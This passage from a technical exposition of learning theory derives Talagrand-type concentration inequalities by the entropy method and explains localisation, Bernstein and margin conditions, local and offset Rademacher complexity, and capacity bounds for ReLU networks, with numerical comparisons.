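In the numerical example, the best choice is ε = 0.68, and the amount added to E[Z] rises from 0.0035 to 0.0045, but each source of error now has its own term. If σ² and E[Z] are both of order 1/n, every term is of order 1/n, a rate that McDiarmid's inequality cannot give. Localisation is designed to produce this case by using the Bernstein condition to bound the variance in terms of the excess risk.

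### The entropy method

Like the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, the entropy method bounds the mean of an exponential, but it uses a differential inequality instead of working one martingale step at a time. The version below follows *Concentration inequalities* (Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, 2012). We take b = 1 and let S = nZ, the supremum of the sums Σᵢ d_f(zᵢ). We can assume that F is finite, because the countable case follows by a limit.

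The entropy of a non-negative random variable Y is

Ent(Y) = E[Y log Y] − E[Y] log E[Y].

Like the variance, it is zero for a constant and never negative. If Y depends on the independent examples z₁, …, zₙ, entropy is sub-additive:

Ent(Y) ≤ Σᵢ E[Entᵢ(Y)],

where Entᵢ is the entropy when only zᵢ is random and the other examples are fixed. This reduces a problem about n examples to n problems about one example each.

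Next, we bound each Entᵢ for Y = e^(λS), with λ > 0. For every constant a > 0, Ent(Y) ≤ E[Y log(Y/a) − Y + a]. Let Sᵢ be the supremum of the sums without the i-th example. Once the other examples are fixed, Sᵢ is a constant, so we can choose a = e^(λSᵢ). With φ(x) = e^x − x − 1, this gives

Ent(e^(λS)) ≤ Σᵢ E[e^(λS) φ(−λ(S − Sᵢ))].

This is a modified logarithmic Sobolev inequality. The original inequality, for Gaussian variables, bounds entropy by the size of a gradient. This version uses the differences S − Sᵢ instead of the gradient.

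These differences have two useful properties. Let f₀ be the predictor that attains S, and fᵢ the one that attains Sᵢ. Comparing the two sums for each predictor gives

d_fᵢ(zᵢ) ≤ S − Sᵢ ≤ d_f₀(zᵢ) ≤ 1.

Since fᵢ does not depend on zᵢ, the lower bound d_fᵢ(zᵢ) on S − Sᵢ has mean zero and variance at most σ² when the other examples are fixed. The upper bounds d_f₀(zᵢ) sum to S, so Σᵢ (S − Sᵢ) ≤ S.

To use both properties, Boucheron and colleagues bound φ by an elementary inequality. For x ≤ 1,

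φ(−λx) ≤ θ(λ)·[x + (x²/2 − x)e^(−λx)],  θ(λ) = φ(−λ)/(1 − e^(−λ)/2).

Put x = S − Sᵢ and multiply by e^(λS). The part with x²/2 − x is then multiplied by e^(λSᵢ), which does not depend on zᵢ. As x²/2 − x decreases for x ≤ 1, we can replace x by its lower limit d_fᵢ(zᵢ), and the mean over zᵢ is at most σ²/2. Jensen's inequality allows us to replace e^(λSᵢ) by the mean of e^(λS) over zᵢ. Adding up over the n examples gives

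Ent(e^(λS)) ≤ θ(λ)·E[e^(λS)(S + nσ²/2)].

Let v = nσ² + 2E[S], so that S + nσ²/2 = (S − E[S]) + v/2. The mean E[S] enters the variance factor v because the differences add up to at most S. Bousquet (2003) develops the argument for a wider family of functions in *Concentration Inequalities for Sub-Additive Functions Using the Entropy Method*.

Let G(λ) = log E[e^(λ(S − E[S]))], the logarithm of the moment generating function of S − E[S]. Dividing the entropy bound by E[e^(λS)] gives the differential inequality

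λG′(λ) − G(λ) ≤ θ(λ)·(G′(λ) + v/2).

To solve it, let k(λ) = φ(λ) + λ/2. Rearranging gives

(G/k)′ ≤ −(v/2)·(λ/k)′.

As λ tends to 0, G/k tends to 0 and λ/k tends to 2. Integrating from 0 therefore gives G/k ≤ (v/2)(2 − λ/k), which simplifies to

G(λ) ≤ vφ(λ).

The right-hand side is exactly the value of G for a Poisson variable with mean v.

Chernoff's bound, which is Markov's inequality for the exponential with the best λ, completes the proof. The choice λ = log(1 + x/v) gives

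Pr(S ≥ E[S] + x) ≤ exp(−v·H(x/v)),  H(u) = (1 + u) log(1 + u) − u.

For a single function, this is Bennett's inequality. H(u) is close to u²/2 for small u, which gives a Gaussian tail. For large u it grows like u log u, which gives a Poisson tail. The form at the start of this section follows from the bound φ(λ) ≤ λ²/(2(1 − λ/3)) for λ < 3, which gives x = √(2vt) + t/3. In the numerical example, this simplification increases the added term by about 0.1%.

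### How the constants improved

Talagrand (1996), in *New concentration inequalities in product spaces*, proved concentration by measuring the distance from a point to a subset of a product space. His bound for empirical processes already had both a Gaussian and a Poisson regime, but with unspecified constants. Its variance factor was E[sup over f of Σᵢ d_f(zᵢ)²], which can be larger than nσ² because the supremum is inside the expectation. The proof is hard, and Boucheron and colleagues say they never got beyond reading it line by line.

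Ledoux (1997), in *On Talagrand's deviation inequalities for product measures*, replaced Talagrand's induction over the coordinates with the entropy method. According to Massart (2000), in *About the Constants in Talagrand's Concentration Inequalities for Empirical Processes*, Ledoux's argument gives the upper tail

Pr(S ≥ E[S] + x) ≤ 2 exp(−x²/(2(42V + 8bx))),

where V is at least nσ². Massart reduced 42 to 8, 8 to 2.5 and the leading 2 to 1, for a slightly smaller variance factor, and also obtained a lower tail. For statistical applications, Massart derived a bound of the form

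Z ≤ (1 + ε)·E[Z] + σ√(2κt/n) + (2.5 + 32/ε)·bt/n

with κ = 4, and conjectured that κ = 1 was possible. For a single function κ = 1 is the best constant, because the normal approximation requires it.

Massart obtained σ² by symmetrisation, which introduces an extra factor of 2. Rio (2002), in *Une inégalité de Bennett pour les maxima de processus empiriques*, avoided this step by using the predictors fᵢ from the proof above. This gave the variance factor nσ² + 2E[S] and hence κ = 1, but the last term was bt/(2n). Bousquet reduced that term to bt/(3n), so for a single function the result agrees exactly with the classical inequality.

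The next table gives the values of these bounds at n = 10,000, δ = 0.01, b = 1, σ² = 0.01 and E[Z] = 0.001. For Massart's bound, it uses the ε that makes the bound smallest.

| Bound | Added to E[Z] |
|---|---|
| McDiarmid | 0.0152 |
| Ledoux | at least 0.026 |
| Massart | 0.0149 |
| Rio | 0.0036 |
| Bousquet | 0.0035 |

At this sample size, whether using the variance improves on McDiarmid's bound depends on the constants. With Ledoux's constants the bound is worse than McDiarmid's, and with Massart's it is barely better. As n grows with σ² fixed and E[Z] shrinking, both bounds eventually depend on σ rather than on the range alone, but the constant 42 in Ledoux's bound still makes its leading term at least √42 (about 6.5) times as large as Bousquet's.

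### The lower tail

An upper bound on Z does not say how far Z can fall below its mean. Klein and Rio proved the sharpest result of this kind. If every d_f lies between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

Z ≥ E[Z] − √(2t(σ² + 2b·E[Z])/n) − bt/n.

The lower-tail bound differs from the upper-tail bound only in its last term, which is three times as large. For σ² = 0.01 and E[Z] = 0.1, the two bounds together imply that Z lies between 0.086 and 0.114 with probability at least 98%.

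The proof is harder because e^(λS) is an increasing and convex function of the individual values d_f(zᵢ) when λ is positive, but not when λ is negative. Klein and Rio therefore add a correction to each sum, based on the logarithm of that sum's own moment generating function, and apply the entropy method to the corrected process. They also prove an upper-tail bound for independent examples with different distributions, with a larger last term of 3bt/(2n), which adds 0.0040 instead of 0.0035 in the numerical example. *Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* (2026) uses these bounds for maxima of empirical processes.

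The lower tail also helps when E[Z] is unknown. The lecture notes *Talagrand's concentration inequality for the suprema of the empirical process* replace E[Z] by a quantity that depends only on the sample and one draw of random signs. Let the functions f in a class have absolute value at most 1/2 and mean square at most σ². Let D be the largest absolute difference between the true mean and the sample average of any f, and let T be the largest absolute value of the sample average after multiplying each f(zᵢ) by its random sign. The upper tail bounds D by a multiple of E[D], symmetrisation gives E[D] ≤ 2E[T], and the lower tail bounds E[T] by a multiple of T. With ε = 1/5 in both tails, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t),

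D ≤ 3T + 4√(2tσ²/n) + 70t/(3n).

For n = 10,000, σ² = 0.01 and a total failure probability of 0.01, the terms after 3T add up to 0.025. The corresponding bound from McDiarmid's inequality was twice the observed complexity plus 0.049. If T and that complexity are about equal, the Talagrand bound is smaller only when they are below about 0.023, because it multiplies the complexity by three instead of two.

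For a neural network, T is as hard to compute as Rad_S, so in practice we need an upper bound on E[Z] from a separate argument. We can substitute this bound because the right-hand side of Bousquet's inequality increases with E[Z], but a loose bound increases both the mean term and the term added to it. Suppose that σ² = 0.01, E[Z] is 0.001 and the best available bound on it is 0.1. Using the bound raises the guarantee for Z from 0.0045 to 0.114. Most of the increase is in the mean term, but the added term also grows from 0.0035 to 0.0141.

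## How does localisation give fast rates with high probability?

Localisation makes the bound depend on predictors whose excess risk is small. Under suitable conditions, their losses differ little from those of the best predictor, so the empirical process fluctuates less over them. The excess risk can then shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For squared loss and a linear class of dimension d, the excess risk is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

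### The circular argument

Let f_ref be the reference predictor, which for now belongs to F and has the lowest risk in it. The excess loss of f is

h_f(x, y) = ℓ_f(x, y) − ℓ_f_ref(x, y),

and its mean E[h_f] is the excess risk of f. An ERM has empirical risk no higher than that of f_ref, so the sample average of its excess loss is at most zero. Hence

E[h_f̂] ≤ E[h_f̂] − (1/n) Σᵢ h_f̂(zᵢ).

The right-hand side is the deviation of a sample average from its mean. If we knew that the excess risk of f̂ was at most r, we would only have to bound this deviation over the smaller class F(r) of predictors with excess risk at most r. Small excess risk implies small variance, which implies small deviation, and by the inequality above this implies an even smaller excess risk.

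Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, describes the argument as an iteration, which avoids circularity by starting from a trivial bound. Let U(r) be a high-probability bound on the deviation over F(r). For losses in [0, 1], the excess risk is at most r₀ = 1, so it is also at most r₁ = U(r₀), then r₂ = U(r₁), and so on. If U(r) = √(0.001r), the successive bounds are 1, 0.032, 0.0056, 0.0024 and 0.0015, and the sequence converges to the fixed point 0.001, where U(r) = r. Each round fails with probability at most e^(−t), so the probability that any of N rounds fails is at most Ne^(−t).

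### The Bernstein condition

The step from small excess risk to small variance needs an assumption. The Bernstein condition requires a constant B such that

E[h_f²] ≤ B · E[h_f] for every f in F.

The excess loss of every f in F(r) then has variance at most Br. *Rejoinder* (2007), a reply to comments on Koltchinskii's paper, credits Bartlett and Mendelson with the name "Bernstein classes".

The condition holds with B = 1 when losses lie in [0, 1] and f_ref never errs, because then h_f = ℓ_f and ℓ_f² ≤ ℓ_f. This covers the earlier class with one perfect classifier and one that errs on 1% of inputs.

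Ohn and Kim, in *Toward fast rates*, verify it for squared loss when |y| ≤ M and |f(x)| ≤ M. As reference they take the true regression function f_ref(x) = E[y | x], which has the lowest risk of all predictors. Factoring the difference of two squares gives

h_f = (y − f)² − (y − f_ref)² = (f_ref − f)(2y − f − f_ref).

The second factor is at most 4M in absolute value, so h_f² ≤ 16M²(f − f_ref)². Expanding (y − f)² around f_ref instead gives

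E[h_f] = E[(f − f_ref)²] + 2E[(y − f_ref)(f_ref − f)].

The cross term is zero because y − f_ref(x) has mean zero for every x. Therefore E[h_f²] ≤ 16M² · E[h_f], and B = 16M².

If the reference is instead f⋆, the best predictor in F, the same constant works when F is convex, meaning that F contains every weighted average of two of its members. A small step from f⋆ towards f then stays inside F and cannot lower the risk, so the cross term is non-negative and E[h_f] is still at least E[(f − f⋆)²].

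Classes of neural networks are not convex, since the average of two networks with W hidden units generally needs 2W units. The Bernstein condition can then fail. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = |x|. Consider networks with a single hidden unit, c + a·max(0, wx + b). Each is monotone in x, so none fits |x| exactly. The best two are ½ + ½max(0, x) and its mirror image ½ + ½max(0, −x), both with risk 1/6. The difference between their losses has mean 0 but second moment 1/24, so no constant B satisfies the condition.

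If the probability of x = 1 rises by a small ε and that of x = −1 falls by the same amount, the first network becomes better by about ε/2. The second moment stays near 1/24, so B must be at least about 1/(12ε). An ERM needs a sample of order 1/ε² to select the better network reliably. So for each n there is a distribution, with ε of order 1/√n, on which the ERM's excess risk is of order 1/√n with constant probability.

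Using the true regression function as the reference avoids this problem, because the calculation with B = 16M² does not require F to be convex, but the approximation error then enters the bound. The regression function usually lies outside F, so f̂ may have higher empirical risk than f_ref, but its empirical risk is still at most that of f⋆. Ohn and Kim use Bernstein's inequality to show that the sample average of h_f⋆ is at most a constant times the approximation error, plus a term of order t/n. High-probability bounds for ReLU networks use this version.

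### The margin condition for classification

For zero-one loss with labels ±1, let η(x) be the probability that y = 1 given x. The best possible classifier f_ref predicts the more likely label. Wherever f disagrees with it, the probability of error rises by |2η(x) − 1|, and the excess loss is +1 or −1. Hence

E[h_f] = E[|2η(x) − 1| · 1(f(x) ≠ f_ref(x))],  E[h_f²] = Pr(f(x) ≠ f_ref(x)),

where 1(·) is the indicator of the condition in brackets. If |2η(x) − 1| ≥ c for every x, the Bernstein condition holds with B = 1/c. For example, if each label is wrong with probability 10%, then c = 0.8 and B = 1.25.

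The margin condition of Mammen and Tsybakov is weaker. It allows inputs on which the two labels are almost equally likely, provided that they are rare: for some C and α, and for every s > 0,

Pr(|2η(x) − 1| ≤ s) ≤ C·s^α.

To see its effect, split the disagreements between f and f_ref into those with |2η(x) − 1| ≤ s and the rest. The first group has probability at most C·s^α, and the second at most E[h_f]/s. Choosing s = E[h_f]^(1/(1+α)) gives

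E[h_f²] ≤ (C + 1) · E[h_f]^κ,  κ = α/(1 + α).

This is a Bernstein condition with exponent κ instead of 1. The variance over F(r) is of order r^κ, so the fluctuation is of order √(r^κ/n). Setting this equal to r gives the rate n^(−1/(2−κ)), which Ohn and Kim obtain up to a logarithmic factor when the complexity of the class allows it. At n = 10,000, this rate is 0.01 for α = 0, 0.0022 for α = 1, and close to 0.0001 for very large α. The margin condition restricts the data distribution, so in general we cannot guarantee it by choosing a different class or learner.

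### Local complexity and its fixed point

Let H be the class of excess losses h_f. For each h in H, let T(h) be a number with Var(h) ≤ T(h) ≤ B · E[h]. Under the Bernstein condition we can take T(h) = E[h²]. The local Rademacher complexity at radius r is the Rademacher complexity of the functions h in H with T(h) ≤ r.

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, bound it by a function ψ with

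ψ(r) ≥ B · Rad_n({h in H : T(h) ≤ r}) for every r ≥ r⋆,

where r⋆ is the fixed point of ψ defined below. They require ψ to be sub-root: it is non-negative and non-decreasing, and ψ(r)/√r is non-increasing. Multiplying r by 4 can therefore at most double ψ(r). Unless ψ is zero everywhere, exactly one positive number r⋆ satisfies ψ(r⋆) = r⋆. For r ≥ r⋆, the sub-root property gives

ψ(r) ≤ √(r/r⋆) · ψ(r⋆) = √(r·r⋆).

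One way to obtain a sub-root function is to enlarge H to its star hull, the set of all functions αh with h in H and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. With T(h) = E[h²], the local complexity of the star hull is always sub-root. Let g be the function in the star hull that best matches the random signs at radius 4r. Then g/2 is also in the star hull, lies within radius r, and matches the signs half as well. The complexity at radius r is therefore at least half the complexity at radius 4r, and the same argument works for other factors.

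### Proving the main bound

The proof covers an ERM whose reference lies in F, so H contains the zero function. It follows the method of Bartlett and colleagues, with slightly tighter bookkeeping. Let w be the length of an interval that contains all values of the functions in H.

**Peeling.** Fix r ≥ r⋆ and divide H into shells. Shell 0 contains the functions with T(h) ≤ r, and shell k contains those with 4^(k−1)·r < T(h) ≤ 4^k·r. Divide every function in shell k by 4^k, and let G be the class of rescaled functions. Each of them has variance at most 4^k·r/16^k ≤ r. Adding up the complexities of the shells gives

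Rad_n(G) ≤ Σₖ 4^(−k) · ψ(4^k·r)/B ≤ (ψ(r)/B) · Σₖ 2^(−k) = 2ψ(r)/B.

The second inequality holds because ψ(4^k·r) ≤ 2^k·ψ(r). Many functions have large variance, but rescaling reduces their contribution enough for the sum to converge.

**Concentration.** Let V be the supremum, over g in G, of the mean of g minus its sample average. By symmetrisation, E[V] ≤ 4ψ(r)/B ≤ 4√(r·r⋆)/B. Bousquet's inequality, in the form that separates the mean from the variance and with ε = 1/5, then gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

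V ≤ 4.8√(r·r⋆)/B + √(2rt/n) + 16wt/(3n).

**Solving for r.** Suppose that V < r/(4B) and that h_f̂ lies in shell k for some k ≥ 1. Its sample average is at most zero, so

E[h_f̂] ≤ 4^k·V < 4T(h_f̂)·V/r ≤ 4B·E[h_f̂]·V/r < E[h_f̂],

which is impossible. So h_f̂ lies in shell 0, where no rescaling took place, and the excess risk is at most V < r/(4B).

It remains to find a small r for which the bound on V is at most r/(4B). That bound has the form A√r + C, with A = 4.8√r⋆/B + √(2t/n) and C = 16wt/(3n). The choice r = 16B²A² + 8BC is large enough, because A√r ≤ r/(8B) + 2BA². The excess risk is then at most r/(4B) = 4BA² + 2C, and (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² gives

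R(f̂) − R(f_ref) ≤ 185·r⋆/B + (16B + 11w)·t/n.

The term √(2rt/n) would give a rate of 1/√n if r were fixed, but r shrinks, so the term becomes part of a term of order t/n.

### The published theorems

Bartlett and colleagues state the result for every function in H, not only for the one that an ERM selects. For every K > 1 and t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), every h in H with a non-negative sample average satisfies

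E[h] ≤ (K/(K − 1)) · (1/n) Σᵢ h(zᵢ) + c₁K·r⋆/B + (11w + c₂BK)·t/n,

with c₁ = 704 and c₂ = 26. If the sample average is negative, the bound holds without the first term. For an ERM we can therefore let K tend to 1, which gives the bound proved above with 704 and 26 in place of 185 and 16.

If ψ bounds the local complexity of the whole star hull, the published constants fall to c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 5. The proof then multiplies each function h with T(h) > r by r/T(h) instead of using shells. The rescaled function stays in the star hull and has variance below r. With this change, the steps above give c₁ = 12 and c₂ = 4.

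Koltchinskii's version doesn't assume the Bernstein condition. It uses the diameter D(r) of F(r), the largest distance between the losses of two predictors in F(r), where the squared distance is at least the variance of the difference. Let φ(r) be the expected supremum, over pairs of predictors in F(r), of the absolute deviation of their loss difference from its mean. For losses in [0, 1], define

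U(r) = φ(r) + √(2t(D(r)² + 2φ(r))/n) + t/(2n).

Fix q > 1 and let r_t be the smallest radius such that U(s) ≤ s/(2q) for every power s = q^(−j) with s ≥ r_t. Then for every r ≥ r_t,

Pr(R(f̂) − R(f⋆) ≥ r) ≤ log_q(q/r) · e^(−t).

If we measure distance by the root mean square, the Bernstein condition implies that D(r) is at most 2√(Br), and we recover a fixed-point bound of the same kind.

The logarithm counts the radii at which Koltchinskii applies Talagrand's inequality. At n = 10,000, t = 4.6 and q = 2, it is at most about 11, so the bound on the failure probability is about 0.11 instead of 0.01. Increasing t by 2.4 brings the bound back to about 0.01. Koltchinskii also proves a version without the logarithm. It applies to classes where φ is bounded by a function that grows more slowly than r raised to some power below 1, and D is bounded by a non-decreasing function whose ratio to r decreases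 as r grows.

Using the diameter can make the bound loose when several different predictors are optimal. In one of Koltchinskii's examples, the input consists of fair random bits, and the loss of the j-th predictor is the j-th bit. All predictors have risk 1/2, so the excess risk of an ERM is always zero, but D(r) does not shrink with r, so r_t stays at order √(t/n) or above. Replacing the diameter with the distance from each near-optimal predictor to the closest predictor that is optimal, or nearly so, lowers the bound to order t/n. The same problem arises for the two mirror-image networks when their risks are exactly equal.

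### A linear class with d dimensions

Let F be the set of all functions in a d-dimensional linear space with values in [−M, M], and let |y| ≤ M. This class is convex, so for squared loss B = 16M² even if the true regression function is not linear. We take T(h_f) = 16M² · E[(f − f⋆)²].

Squared loss is 4M-Lipschitz on this range, so the contraction lemma bounds the local complexity of H by 4M times that of the differences f − f⋆ with E[(f − f⋆)²] ≤ s, where s = r/(16M²). Koltchinskii computes the complexity of such a set with a basis e₁, …, e_d whose members are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. Each difference has the form Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ with Σⱼ aⱼ² ≤ s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

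(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ(xᵢ) ≤ √s · √(Σⱼ ((1/n) Σᵢ σᵢeⱼ(xᵢ))²).

Each of the d squares on the right has mean 1/n, so the complexity is at most √(sd/n). Multiplying by 4M gives √(rd/n) for H. We can therefore choose ψ(r) = B√(rd/n), and solving ψ(r) = r gives

r⋆ = B²d/n.

The values of h_f lie in an interval of length w = 8M², so with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) − R(f⋆) ≤ 2,960M²·d/n + 344M²·log(1/δ)/n.

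Both terms shrink like 1/n, and log(1/δ) adds to the dimension instead of multiplying it. However, the constants are large. The next table compares this bound with the earlier one from McDiarmid's inequality for d = 10, δ = 0.01 and M = 1/2, which ensures that the loss never exceeds 1.

| n | Without localisation | Localised, constants 185 and 16 | Localised, published constants 704 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
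| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.78 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0096 | 0.0078 | 0.029 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00096 | 0.000078 | 0.00029 |

Localisation improves on the simpler bound only above about 660,000 examples, or 9 million with the published constants. Bartlett and colleagues say their constant is large because the excess-loss class is not star-shaped, meaning that scaling one of its functions towards zero can give a function outside the class. They expect that further work would reduce the constant considerably.

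The fixed point also adapts to infinite-dimensional classes, such as those used in kernel methods, which measure the size of a function using a similarity score between inputs. For the unit ball of such functions, the local complexity at radius r is at most √((2/n) Σᵢ min(r, λᵢ)), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of an operator built from the similarity score. Each eigenvalue above r contributes r to the sum and smaller ones contribute less, so the effective dimension depends on the radius.

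Bartlett and colleagues replace these eigenvalues with those of the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs, so the fixed point can be computed from the sample. The fixed point is at most of order 1/√n, and of order log(n)/n if the eigenvalues decay exponentially. *Rejoinder* discusses finer definitions of local complexity but calls the fixed-point approach "much more practical".

### Replacing the Bernstein condition by a condition on the learner

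The Bernstein condition rules out many improper learners. Its left-hand side is never negative, so no predictor that the learner can return may have lower risk than the reference. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius, in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, assume a property of the learner instead. Suppose that it returns predictors from a class F′, which may be larger than F. The offset condition with parameter γ > 0 requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

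R_n(f̂) − R_n(f⋆) ≤ −γ · (1/n) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ))² + ε(δ).

Up to the error term ε(δ), f̂ must fit the sample better than f⋆ does, by an amount that grows with the squared distance between their predictions. An ordinary ERM is only guaranteed to fit the sample at least as well as f⋆.

Adding this inequality to the usual decomposition bounds the excess risk by ε(δ) plus the supremum, over f in F′, of

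[R(f) − R(f⋆)] − [R_n(f) − R_n(f⋆)] − γ · (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ))².

The negative term penalises predictors far from f⋆, so they rarely attain the supremum. This has the effect of localisation without an explicit radius. The corresponding measure for a class Q of functions is the offset Rademacher complexity,

Rad_off(Q, γ) = E[sup over q in Q of {(1/n) Σᵢ (σᵢq(xᵢ) − γq(xᵢ)²) − γE[q(x)²]}].

Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan introduced offset complexity for independent examples, without the last term, in *Learning with Square Loss* (2015). For linear functions q(x) = ⟨v, x⟩ with x in d dimensions, they maximise the quadratic expression in v exactly. If the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is invertible, averaging this maximum over the signs gives d/(4γn). This yields the rate d/n without solving a fixed-point equation.

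Their general bound for bounded functions holds only in expectation, and their high-probability version needs an additional assumption on the distribution of the inputs. Kanade and colleagues removed this assumption. Suppose that labels and predictions lie in [−b, b], that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, and that the learner satisfies the offset condition. Write L′ = L + γb, and let F′ − f⋆ be the set of differences f − f⋆ with f in F′. Their Theorem 3.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂,

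R(f̂) − R(f⋆) ≤ c·L′·Rad_off(star(F′ − f⋆), γ/L′) + c′·L′²·log(1/δ₁)/(γn) + ε(δ₂),

where c and c′ are universal constants and star denotes the star hull. Apart from ε, the dependence on the failure probability is logarithmic. This is what the authors mean by an exponential tail: the probability of exceeding the first term by s falls exponentially in s.

The tail bound comes from a concentration inequality for the offset process, which replaces Talagrand's. Let S be n times the supremum of the process, and let q be the function that attains it. Then S = A − Q₂, where A is linear in q and Q₂ is a quadratic penalty. For 0 < λ < 1, the star hull contains λq, whose value λA − λ²Q₂ is at most S. Substituting A = S + Q₂ gives λ(1 − λ)Q₂ ≤ (1 − λ)S, and letting λ tend to 1 shows that Q₂ ≤ S. Since Q₂ is γ times a sum of squares of q, that sum is at most S/γ.

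The same squares control how much S changes when we replace one example. The variance of S is therefore at most a constant η times E[S], and the exponential version of this argument gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

S ≤ E[S] + √(2ηt·E[S]) + ηt ≤ 2E[S] + (3/2)ηt.

Dividing by n gives the term of order log(1/δ₁)/n. The variance appears separately in Talagrand's inequality, and we need the Bernstein condition to control it. Here the negative quadratic terms control it automatically.

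Several learners satisfy the offset condition:

- An ERM over a convex class satisfies it if the loss is strongly convex, as squared loss is. More generally, if the Bernstein condition E[(f − f⋆)²] ≤ E[h_f]/γ holds for every distribution, it also holds for the distribution that puts mass 1/n on each training example. The best predictor for that distribution is f̂, and the inequality becomes the offset condition with ε = 0.
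- Audibert's star algorithm first finds an ERM in F and then minimises the empirical risk over all line segments that join it to other members of F. For squared loss, Liang and colleagues prove the condition with γ = 1/18 and ε = 0, even if F is not convex.
- The midpoint estimator averages an ERM with another predictor of nearly minimal empirical risk, chosen so that the average fits the sample best. For a finite class and a strongly convex loss, it satisfies the condition with a positive ε(δ) of order log(N/δ)/n.
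- Mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that includes gradient descent, satisfies it for linear predictors and strongly convex losses if training stops at the right time. That time depends on the unknown f⋆, so the result proves that a good stopping time exists without identifying it.

For a finite class of N predictors, the star algorithm and the midpoint estimator reach excess risk of order log(N/δ)/n under a strongly convex loss. A learner that must return one of the N predictors can do no better than 1/√n in the worst case.

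In the example with mirror-image networks, the star algorithm does not have to pick the better network, because it can average the two. The average has risk 1/8, compared with 1/6 for each network alone, so its excess risk over the best single network is negative. This improvement requires a second hidden unit. For larger networks, the star algorithm is also hard to run as defined, because both steps require minimising the empirical risk exactly.

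## How large is the expected term for a class of neural networks?

For networks with 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on 10,000 examples, a norm-based bound gives E[Z] ≤ 0.2 if the product of the two weight matrices' norms is at most 5. A bound based on the number of weights gives 1.25 for the same class, which is vacuous. McDiarmid's inequality adds only 0.015 at δ = 0.01, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on how we bound the mean.

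Symmetrisation shows that E[Z] is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the loss class, and both methods bound that complexity. Below, p is the number of weights, L the number of affine layers and W the width. The activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z).

### Counting labellings

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of binary classifiers is the largest n for which the class can label some set of n inputs in all 2ⁿ ways. The analogue for real-valued functions is the pseudo-dimension, the largest n for which there are inputs x₁, …, xₙ and thresholds r₁, …, rₙ such that, for every subset of the inputs, some f in the class has f(xᵢ) > rᵢ exactly when xᵢ is in that subset.

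If we supply the threshold rᵢ as an extra input and subtract it from the output, comparing f(xᵢ) with rᵢ becomes comparing the new output with zero. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most the VC dimension of a network with one more input and one more weight, as *A general approximation lower bound in Lᵖ norm* (2022) notes.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with p weights and L layers lies between

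c·pL·log(p/L) and C·pL·log p

for constants c and C. For the upper bound, fix the n inputs and vary the weights. As long as no hidden unit switches between zero and positive output on any input, the network's output is a polynomial in the weights. The input to a unit in layer i has degree at most i. If layer i has kᵢ units, and there are pᵢ weights up to and including that layer, we have n·kᵢ polynomials in pᵢ variables. A lemma of Warren limits how many patterns of signs they can form. Multiplying over the layers bounds the number of labellings:

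Π(n) ≤ ∏ᵢ 2(2e·i·n·kᵢ/pᵢ)^(pᵢ).

If the network can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of n points, then 2ⁿ ≤ Π(n), so n is at most of order (p₁ + … + p_L)·log p. The sum counts each weight in its own layer and again in every later layer, so weights near the input raise this bound more than weights near the output.

The lower-bound construction stores labels in the binary digits of the weights and uses the later layers to extract several digits at a time. Extra layers can therefore increase the VC dimension even when p stays the same.

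### Covering the class with a grid of weights

The covering number N(ε) of a class is the smallest number of its members such that every function in the class is within distance ε of one of them. Here, the distance between two functions is their largest difference over inputs in [0, 1]^d.

For networks, we can build a cover by rounding the weights. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) does this by tracking how a small change in the weights spreads from layer to layer. Suppose that d ≤ W and that all weights, including biases, are at most B ≥ 1 in absolute value. Change each one by at most h. Let U_k be the largest output of any unit in layer k, and D_k the largest change in such an output. Then

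U_k ≤ B(W·U_(k−1) + 1),  D_k ≤ BW·D_(k−1) + h(W·U_(k−1) + 1).

In the bound on D_k, the first term comes from changes in earlier layers and the other from changes in this layer's own weights. Applying ReLU increases neither quantity. Starting from U₀ ≤ 1 and D₀ = 0, induction gives U_k ≤ (B(W + 1))^k and

D_L ≤ h·L·(W + 1)^L·B^(L−1).

Choose h so that the right-hand side equals ε. A grid with spacing 2h needs at most 1 + B/h values for each weight, so

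log N(ε) ≤ p·log(1 + L(W + 1)^L·B^L/ε).

The effect of a change in the weights on the network's output can grow exponentially with depth, but taking the logarithm reduces this growth to a factor of about L. For the earlier network with 11,301 weights, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on log N(ε) is about 221,000. This is only about 12% smaller than 251,000, the logarithm of the size of the finite class obtained by storing each weight in 32 bits.

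A better choice of cover would not help much, because *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds of the same order, W²L·log((W + 1)^L·B^L/ε), for fully connected networks with W and L at least 60.

A cover based on the pseudo-dimension v needs no limit on the weights, because it measures distance only on the n sample inputs. For functions with absolute value at most 1 and n ≥ v, Jiao and colleagues bound its size by (4en/(εv))^v. They use this bound for ReLU networks, and they use covers of the weights for smooth activations such as tanh.

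### Dudley's entropy integral

Massart's lemma turns a cover into a bound on the complexity. If N functions each have root mean square at most r on the sample, their Rademacher complexity is at most r√(2 log N/n). For functions with absolute value at most 1, replacing each by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the complexity by at most ε, so

Rad_S(F) ≤ ε + √(2 log N(ε)/n).

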